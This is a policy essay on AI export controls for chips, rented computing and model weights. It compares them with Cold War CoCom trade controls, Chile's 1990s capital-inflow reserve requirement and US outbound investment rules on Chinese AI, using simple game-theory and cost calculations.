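After Spain joined in 1985 and Australia in 1989, CoCom had seventeen members: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. Officials met in Paris and kept three lists, which according to a CIA paper covered industrial goods, munitions and atomic energy. No treaty bound the members. They coordinated national controls under what the paper calls a "gentleman's agreement", so each government had to police its own exporters. A member could ask for an exception if an item was unlikely to have a military use, and in the 1970s there were thousands of such exceptions each year.

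*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) draws three lessons from this history, one of which is that control lists grow. They grew because many civilian technologies had military uses, Washington added restrictions to punish Soviet behaviour, and politicians attacked officials who seemed too lenient. In the 1980s the Pentagon still wanted controls on personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Longer lists are harder to enforce and give allies more reason to defect. The US list was a third longer than CoCom's, according to *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc*, a 1984 press report.

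The Soviet Union got much of the restricted technology despite trade controls. By the early 1980s, about 1,000 KGB agents were working to steal it. Some companies also sold it willingly. Japan's Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg supplied advanced milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers.

The third lesson is that controls strain alliances. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, Washington extended its sanctions to European companies supplying a Soviet pipeline. European governments told the companies to ignore the sanctions and fulfil their contracts. Lind and Mastanduno expect more such trouble over China. Trade with the Soviet bloc was never more than 10% of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

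### Did CoCom slow Soviet technology?

Lind and Mastanduno blame the Soviet lag mainly on central planning, which gave factory managers little reason to adopt new methods. For example, AFSA's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* reports that Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, but that a 1975 survey found that 85% of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand.

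There is a good case that the controls mattered too. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export-control work, estimated in 1978 that the controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Philip Hanson, who wrote the standard study of Soviet technology imports, thought the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. AFSA adds that the Soviet Union lobbied hard against the controls, which suggests its leaders thought the controls were hurting the country.

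The best evidence that Soviet industry could use the Western technology it acquired is the Pentagon's analysis of leaked KGB documents. The Pentagon concluded that these acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. The Pentagon wanted stricter controls, so its estimate may be too high, but even half that effect would be substantial.

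A delay of a few years made a modest difference to the Cold War, which lasted four decades. It could matter more in AI if the most important advances are coming soon. But Lind and Mastanduno point out that Chinese companies are much better than Soviet ones were at using and improving the technology they get, so a leak of the same size would probably help China more.

### Two suppliers and one buyer

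CoCom's trouble with its members follows from simple incentives. Suppose countries A and B are the only makers of a chip that a rival wants. A country that sells alone earns 6 units of profit, and if both sell they earn 3 each. If the rival gets the chips from anyone, A and B each suffer 5 units of harm to their security. The payoffs, with A's first, are:

| | B restricts | B sells |
|---|---|---|
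| A restricts | 0, 0 | −5, 1 |
| A sells | 1, −5 | −2, −2 |

A does better by selling, whatever B does. It gets 1 instead of 0 if B restricts, and −2 instead of −5 if B sells. B faces the same choice, so both sell and each get −2, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both restricted.

Monitoring can change the result if a country caught selling faces a penalty. Suppose the penalty is 4, perhaps from losing access to the other country's chipmaking machines. If B restricts, A will too as long as the chance of detection is above 25%, because the expected penalty then exceeds the 1 that A would gain by selling. If B sells, A gains 3 by selling as well, so the chance of detection must be above 75% to deter it.

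Between those figures, each country restricts only if it trusts the other to do so. Toshiba had refused Soviet requests for milling machines, but it reconsidered after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment. Monitoring therefore helps reassure honest suppliers as well as catch cheats.

The speed of detection matters when the only penalty for cheating is that the other country starts selling too. A country that cheats then gains 1 a year until the other finds out, and loses 2 a year afterwards. If its government values each year's result at 70% of the previous year's, cheating leaves it worse off overall if the other country finds out after three years, but better off if it takes four.

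Real allies have unequal stakes. Lind and Mastanduno argue that the United States faces more military risk from China than its partners do, while they have more to lose in trade. Suppose B suffers only 2 units of harm instead of 5. It would get 4 by selling alone, so even certain detection would only cancel the gain. A could pay B 1.5 to restrict and withhold the money if it caught B selling. B would comply if the chance of detection was above 73%, and both countries would do better than if both sold.

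These detection rates are plausible for large numbers of chips, which governments can trace through customs records, inspections and location software. To track rented computing, governments would need to see the operators' customer records. They have almost no way to check whether an ally has copied a file of model weights.

### States that control a hub

The supplier problem is easier to solve if everyone depends on one company or network. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining the hub that others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

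The state also needs suitable laws and agencies. With its European allies, the United States could use SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments, both to collect information and to cut off other countries. On the internet, it could collect information from American companies but had no legal means to make them cut off other countries. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was an attempt to create a chokepoint for hosted models through export law.

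Farrell and Newman note that the oil market has no single point of control because buyers can choose among many sellers. Published model weights also lack a single point of control, but advanced chips have one, above all at TSMC and ASML.

Farrell and Newman also predict that using a hub for coercion will lead other countries to build alternatives. They think allies pose the greatest danger to American power because these countries already control important parts of the networks or could credibly build their own.

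Europe built its satellite navigation system, Galileo, partly to avoid depending on the US Global Positioning System (GPS). The US military runs GPS and deliberately limited civilian accuracy to about 100 metres until May 2000. Inside GNSS's *Inside Galileo* explains that Washington could have restored the limit later, which worried European governments. ESA's *Why Europe needs Galileo* calls independence the chief reason for building a separate system, though Lembke's *The Politics of Galileo* also describes a race for market share.

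Europe approved Galileo in 1999 and went ahead even after the United States improved the GPS signal. The original budget was €3.4 billion, but ITS International later put the total at $11 billion, about twice as much. Initial services began in December 2016, according to Space Odyssey Hub's *Galileo Navigation Constellation*, so Europe took 17 years to build an alternative to GPS, which was free throughout. Most users had no reason to give up GPS, but the United States could no longer deprive Europe of satellite navigation by switching GPS off.

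A 17-year project would be far too slow for AI chips. Woodward and Rogoyski report that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. Most American allies that want more independence will probably turn to open-weight models before they try to match Nvidia. China is more likely to build a full alternative, and it has much stronger reasons to do so than Europe had to build an alternative to GPS.

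### No border to cross

Customs officers can stop a crate of chips at a port, but they have nothing to inspect when a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, because only data crosses the border. The same is true of questions sent to a hosted model.

Defenders of the comparison reply that trade controls have long covered more than goods. In 1985 CoCom's members endorsed work on controlling exports of technical know-how, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The November 2026 rule also works through the chips, which have to cross a border at some point. This point about borders is a good reply for a new data centre but a much weaker one for a data centre that already has its chips.

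### The same chip, different uses

Licensing each shipment separately is a poor way to judge harm that depends on what people do with the goods and how many they combine. This problem is greatest for chips and rented computing. For example, a shipment of 500 chips that seems harmless alone may complete a cluster of 10,000.

CoCom had a similar problem with civilian goods. Western companies equipped the Soviet truck factory at Kama River, and some of its trucks carried troops into Afghanistan in 1979. In 1991 the National Academies recommended that CoCom approve more industrial exports, with conditions on their use and checks afterwards. Supporters of the comparison can fairly say that trade controls have long included licences based on use.

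The comparison with trade controls fails on inspection. An inspector can see what a truck factory makes by visiting it, but can't tell what a data centre's chips are doing by looking at the racks.

Some harm also involves no transfer. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much of the near-term risk comes from how companies deploy and contain capable models. For example, a stricter export licence would not have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face.

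### A tariff protects producers, an export restriction doesn't

A tariff on foreign chips helps domestic chipmakers raise prices and win customers, while an export restriction takes customers away from them. An industry therefore tends to lobby for tariffs but against export controls. Nvidia, for example, has lobbied against controls on chip exports.

Broad controls can be costly. A speaker at the Heritage Foundation estimated that export controls covered about $80 billion of American foreign sales in 1985. About 70% of that was technology so basic that Washington had recently sold it to China without controls. American satellite makers' share of the world market fell from 63% in 1998 to 41% in 2005. Lind and Mastanduno attribute this decline to controls that led foreign companies to design products without American parts.

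Something similar could happen with AI. Winter-Levy (2024), in *The AI Export Dilemma*, notes that Saudi Arabia, which faced limits on buying American chips, had invested $400 million in the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. But he also reports that supporters of controls think China is unlikely to export many advanced chips while it has too few for itself.

Supporters of the trade comparison can point out that export restrictions help some domestic buyers. If chips can't go to China, more are available to Americans, much as a ban on grain exports can make bread cheaper at home. A chipmaker also loses little from a refused sale if it can sell the same chip elsewhere. Both points are strongest during a shortage. As the satellite case shows, domestic producers can lose sales once foreign competitors have had several years to catch up.

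### Thresholds that age

A machine that can cut quiet submarine propellers will still be able to do so in ten years, so a government can leave it on a control list. A threshold for chips goes out of date much faster. At the earlier price of $30,000 each, the 758 H100s that exceed the November rule's limit cost about $22.7 million. If performance per dollar doubles every two to two and a half years, the same computing power will cost $4 million to $5.7 million five years later.

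Over time, the threshold catches ordinary companies whose computers are no longer close to the frontier. Better algorithms also let a customer just below the threshold train a more capable model than before. Raising the threshold helps the ordinary companies but lets customers below it train even more capable models. Thresholds based on the number of operations used to train a model have the same difficulty.

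Defenders of the comparison are partly right that outdated thresholds are an administrative problem. They point out that CoCom adopted continuous reviews of its lists in 1985. But frequent changes are hard for governments to coordinate. When Washington announced recent controls before its partners did, Chinese companies used the gap to stockpile chips and chipmaking machines. A government could reduce the need for revisions by defining its limit as a fraction of the best available chip's performance. It would still have to decide separately whether a fixed amount of computing had become more dangerous.

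### A copy is not a quantity

Trade controls can leak and still work, because a smuggled chip is only one chip. Suppose a government allows 50 shipments of 1,000 chips, and each has a 2% chance of reaching a forbidden buyer. On average that buyer gets 1,000 chips, or 2% of the total. Now suppose 50 organisations each hold a copy of a model's weights, with the same 2% chance of a leak. The chance of at least one leak is

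1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%,

if the risks are independent, and one leak gives the thief the whole model.

Governments have applied trade controls to designs and software for decades, though the encryption rules of the 1990s are a discouraging precedent. A licence can still affect the first release of a model. But protecting unreleased weights is more like keeping a secret than limiting imports or exports. A government that treated each copy of the weights as a small quantity of a traded good would badly underestimate the damage from the first leak.

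### One company instead of seventeen governments

CoCom needed seventeen governments to agree on what to restrict, but a government can restrict a hosted model through a single company. The June order to Anthropic had worldwide effect within a day, and no ally had to pass a law. The same is partly true of chips. When Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 to China in November 2026, no foreign government could make up for the lost supply by issuing more licences.

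This is convenient for a government with authority over the company, but it makes the policy depend on that company's systems and interests. That dependence affected Americans who lost access in June. Treaties usually take years to negotiate, which gives customers some warning.

Defenders of the trade comparison would say that a company has this power only while nobody else can supply something similar. Anthropic could withdraw its own models in June, but it couldn't stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3's weights the following month. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers will find a way around any single point of control. It recommends limits on computing power, checks on cloud customers and controls on the use of models, all shared among allies so that customers can't move to a country with looser rules. These measures would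 again depend on allies, each of which has an incentive to sell.

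## Where does the comparison with capital controls fail?

Capital controls are limits or taxes on money that crosses a country's borders, such as foreign loans or purchases of shares. Governments use them to steady an economy, and most of what makes them work has no equivalent in computing. They look like a better model for rented computing power than trade controls do because money also crosses borders without a customs inspection and may stay for only a few weeks. Their one useful idea for computing is to charge by length of stay.

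Controls on capital outflows slow a panic in which people sell the country's currency all at once, while controls on inflows are meant to prevent the conditions for a panic. When a country raises interest rates to fight inflation, foreigners lend it more money. They buy its currency to do so, which pushes up the exchange rate and makes its exports more expensive. The extra money also counteracts the higher rates. If the loans are short-term, foreign lenders can all refuse to renew them in the same month, and a bank that has lent the money on for ten years can't get it back in time to repay them.

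### Chile's reserve requirement

In June 1991, Chile's central bank began requiring anyone who borrowed abroad to place an interest-free deposit with it equal to 20% of the loan. In 1992 it raised the share to 30% and held every deposit for a full year, however short the loan. De Gregorio, Edwards and Valdés (2000) calculated the cost of this requirement in *Controls on Capital Inflows*.

Suppose an investor borrows $1 million abroad at 6% to invest in Chile. The central bank takes $300,000, so the investor gives up $18,000 of interest over the year and has $700,000 left to invest. The lost interest is 2.6% of that $700,000. An investor who stays for a year therefore loses 2.6% a year. One who stays for three months loses the same amount in a quarter of the time, which is equivalent to 10.3% a year. Over five years the cost is only 0.5% a year. As a formula:

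annual cost ≈ i × u/(1 − u) × h/k,

where i is the interest rate abroad, u is the share deposited, h is how long the central bank holds the deposit and k is how long the investment lasts. (De Gregorio and colleagues also give a cost of about 7% for 90 days, but their more exact formula produces 10.7% with these inputs.)

If Chilean interest rates were 5 percentage points above foreign ones and the exchange rate didn't change, a three-month investment would lose money but a one-year investment would be profitable. The central bank could therefore discourage short-term investment without judging individual investors.

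### Longer loans, but no less money

Short-term debt fell from 19.4% of Chile's foreign debt in 1990 to 4.8% in 1997. De Gregorio and colleagues estimated that Chile's reserve requirement reduced short-term inflows by 0.5 to 1% of GDP per quarter, but found no significant effect on total inflows. Longer-term money replaced the short-term money. The effect on the exchange rate was small, and its direction varied with the method they used.

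The timing complicates this result. Short-term debt was still 18% of the total in 1994, two years after the requirement rose to 30%, and most of the fall came after Chile tightened the rules in 1995. Some of the change may also have come from investors describing short-term money as long-term.

Investors kept finding ways to pay less. For a time they could make the deposit in Japanese yen, which paid less interest than dollars, so they gave up less interest by leaving the money idle. At a yen interest rate of 2%, for example, the cost of a one-year investment falls from 2.6% to 0.9%. Chile required dollars from January 1995, and that July it extended the deposit requirement to foreigners who bought Chilean shares through certificates traded in the United States. De Gregorio and colleagues questioned how far a government should rely on a measure that weakens unless officials keep revising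 it.

Using data for 1987 to 1996, Valdés-Prieto and Soto (1998) found in *The Effectiveness of Capital Controls* that exempt short-term money had replaced the taxed kind, so total short-term credit to private borrowers did not fall. *The Chilean-Style of Capital Controls*, by contrast, concluded that the requirement had affected both the volume and the maturity of inflows despite evasion. The papers may disagree partly because data ending in 1996 miss the year when the short-term share fell fastest. There is fairly good evidence that the requirement lengthened maturities, but only weak evidence that it reduced total inflows.

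The requirement also made borrowing more expensive for small and new Chilean companies. Large companies could avoid most of the charge by issuing long-term bonds abroad, but small and new ones usually couldn't. Chile cut the rate to 10% in June 1998 and to zero that September, when money was leaving the country and the peso was under pressure.

The International Monetary Fund's *Review of The Institutional View* (2022) keeps its earlier position that capital controls can be useful in some circumstances but shouldn't replace necessary changes in economic policy. The main change, as Adrian, Gopinath and colleagues (2022) explain in *Why the IMF is Updating its View on Capital Flows*, is that countries may use some measures before a surge of foreign money begins. The case for acting early carries over well to chips, because a large cluster can also build up gradually.

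### Charging for the length of a rental

Rented chip-hours are the closest thing in computing to short-term loans, because the operator can meter them, price them by length of rental and cut them off. A government could therefore require each foreign customer to leave a deposit for a year, as Chile did with foreign capital.

A deposit like Chile's would discourage the wrong customers. Chile worried about money that might leave too soon, but a government that fears a powerful model should worry about a customer that stays long enough to finish training it. Suppose the deposit is $1 million, held for a year, so the customer loses $60,000 in interest at 6%. A customer that rents 757 H100s at $2 per chip-hour pays about $1.1 million a month, so the deposit adds 5.5% to the cost of a one-month experiment. It adds only 1.1% to the cost of a five-month rental, which is about long enough to repeat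 DeepSeek-V3's training run.

The charge would have to rise with use instead. Suppose customers pay an extra $1 for each chip-hour beyond the first 500,000 in a year. The one-month customer uses 545,000 hours and pays 4% more. The DeepSeek-V3 run takes 2.79 million hours, so its cost rises by 41%. A rich developer could still pay, so the government would need a firm limit to stop it.

Customers could split their rentals to avoid a rising charge, much as investors in Chile relabelled their loans. Regulators would have a harder job than Chile's central bank did, because operators in many countries sell computing power and no single authority sees all the contracts. A fixed deposit would also be easy for ByteDance to pay and hard for a university, just as Chile's deposit was harder on small borrowers.

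### Why chips and weights don't fit

A delivered chip is more like a factory that a foreign investor has built, because it stays in the country and the seller can't take it back. Chile wanted this kind of investment and designed its charge to favour it. A government that restricts chip exports has the opposite preference, because the chips that stay longest provide the most computing power. A Chilean-style discount for long stays would favour selling chips over renting them out, even though the seller keeps much less control over a chip it has sold.

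Chile was also protecting itself from money coming in, whereas the United States restricts chips going out. Countries that limit outflows of money usually do so because they need the money at home. The January 2026 condition that chip exports to China must not cause shortages for US customers is similar, but most of the other conditions concern what the recipient might do with the chips.

The comparison fails for model weights because a developer that sends them abroad still has the complete file, whereas a bank that sends $100 million abroad has $100 million less. A central bank can hold back 30% of a loan and leave the borrower with a useful 70%, but holding back 30% of the weights would usually leave a model that doesn't work. A minimum-stay rule makes no sense either, because returning the file doesn't remove the copies. The government could demand a cash deposit against misuse, but the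 amount would have to reflect the harm that every later copy might do, not the size of one transfer.

### No currency and no central bank

Chile's measure was part of a connected system. Foreign loans affected the peso, the peso affected every exporter, and interest rates affected how much foreigners wanted to lend. Officials could watch these prices and adjust the requirement. The balance of payments, a country's accounts with the rest of the world, also links these flows. If a country spends more abroad than it earns, it has to borrow the difference, sell assets or use its reserves.

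Foreign demand for chips can raise local rents, much as foreign money can push up a currency, but the effect is mostly confined to the market for computing. If foreign customers rent most of the chips in Malaysia, local companies may pay more for computing, and a charge on foreign customers could then protect local ones. But unlike a stronger currency, higher chip rents don't make Malaysian palm-oil exporters less competitive. Computing hours rented to foreigners also don't have to balance hours rented from them, so officials have no overall account that would reveal a missing cluster.

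Computing also has no equivalent of a central bank. Chile's central bank set interest rates as well as collecting the deposits, and a central bank can usually lend its own currency to a domestic bank that runs short. No agency can create a million chips in an emergency. The Bureau of Industry and Security has no chips to lend, though it can let someone buy or rent existing ones.

The comparison fails mainly because the two kinds of control have different purposes. Chile could call its capital controls a partial success even though total inflows didn't fall, because the country became less exposed to a sudden withdrawal. If a control on computing power only lengthened contracts without reducing the total, customers could train the same models as before. Evasion also matters more for computing controls. A reserve requirement still makes a country safer if a tenth of foreign loans escape it,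 but a single large cluster that escapes a computing control may be enough to train the model that the government fears.

### American money in Chinese AI

Since 2 January 2025, the United States has used one form of capital control directly on AI by restricting American investment in Chinese companies that develop AI, advanced chips or quantum technology. The aim is very different from Chile's. The U.S. Treasury's *Additional Information on Final Regulations Implementing Outbound Investment Executive Order (E.O. 14105)* (2024) emphasises the benefits that come with the money, such as management help, contacts, prestige and easier access to further finance.

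The rule binds US citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. It covers purchases of shares in private companies, joint ventures, new factories and some loans that give the lender rights like those of a shareholder. Investors may still buy publicly traded shares, and they may put up to $2 million into a foreign fund as passive partners. Investors cannot apply for a licence and must decide for themselves whether a deal is banned, needs a report to the Treasury within 30 days of completion, or falls outside the rule.

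The Treasury proposed a much stricter version in October 2026. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) and Legal 500's *Outbound Investment 2.0* (2026) describe the changes:

| What the Chinese company does | Rule in force | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁴ if the data is mainly biological | Ban | Ban |
| Trains a model with more than 10²³ operations | Report | Ban |
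| Develops AI for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Ban | Ban |
| Develops other, smaller AI systems | Mostly unrestricted | Ban |
| Designs or makes advanced chips | Ban | Ban, extended to fast memory and some other types |
| Designs or makes other chips | Report | Report |

The current computing limit is generous. Assuming the chips ran at 40% of peak speed, DeepSeek-V3's 2.79 million chip-hours come to about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the limit. Judged on computing alone, an American could therefore have invested in the company behind the model and would only have had to report it. The Treasury now argues that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models".

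Abandoning thresholds removes the need to update them, but the proposed ban is so broad that it would cover a Chinese company selling a booking assistant built on someone else's model. Holland & Knight expects it to reach most China-based companies with an AI product. The exemption for publicly traded shares would remain, so K&L Gates expects the ban to fall mainly on private and venture investment (*US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions*, 2026). The exemption weakens the ban less than it seems to, because someone who buys existing Alibaba shares from another investor gives Alibaba no new money and probably no advice, though an active market makes it easier for the company to raise money later.

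The Outbound Investment Security Program has a firmer legal basis than it once did. Mondaq's *Codifying The Outbound Investment Security Program* traces the original rule to President Biden's executive order of August 2023, which relied on a 1977 law on economic emergencies. In December 2025 Congress passed the COINS Act, which authorises the programme directly and requires a new final rule by 13 March 2027. The existing rule applies until the new one takes effect. The act will expire seven years after enactment unless Congress renews it, according to *COINS Act* (2026), an article on Military.com.

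There is little evidence of what the rule has achieved. The Treasury has received about 100 reports since January 2025, or roughly five a month, according to Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026). The count doesn't show how much investment the rule prevented, because an investor who abandons a deal has nothing to report.

Enforcement has at least given investors a reason to check small deals. National Law Review's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) describes a $200,000 penalty on the American company Amidi, whose Chinese fund had put about $92,000 into a robotics company. The investment was apparently legal, but Amidi hadn't reported it. The Treasury also reportedly questioned the venture capital firm Benchmark about a $75 million funding round it led for the Chinese AI company Manus (Torres Trade Law's *Outbound Enforcement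 Has Started; Treasury Contacting U.S. Investors* (2025)). The Treasury may struggle to enforce the rules on a large scale. Congress authorised up to $150 million for the programme, but Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) reports a budget request of less than $10 million and seven new staff.

Other investors can replace American money more easily than other chipmakers can replace Nvidia. China has its national chip fund, and its companies can also raise money from investors in other countries. The Financial Times reported that Saudi Aramco's venture fund was a minority investor in Zhipu AI's funding round of about $400 million in 2024. The US rule doesn't bind a Saudi fund unless Americans direct the deal. The COINS Act encourages officials to persuade allies to adopt similar rules, and the European Union has begun to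 consider one.

Investments can also change legal nationality more easily than chips can. In *The Global Compute Cartel*, the investor karimalmansour writes that a Canadian company can transfer a mine to a Dutch company without moving anything, while a chip stays under US export law because of the American technology in it. The proposed investment rule is based on who controls a company and where its managers work, to stop a Chinese AI company from escaping the rule just by registering in Singapore.

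If the rule does slow Chinese AI, it will probably be because start-ups lose American investors' advice and contacts, which are harder to replace than cash. That effect would be hard to detect, since founders could get similar help from Chinese investors who have worked in Silicon Valley.
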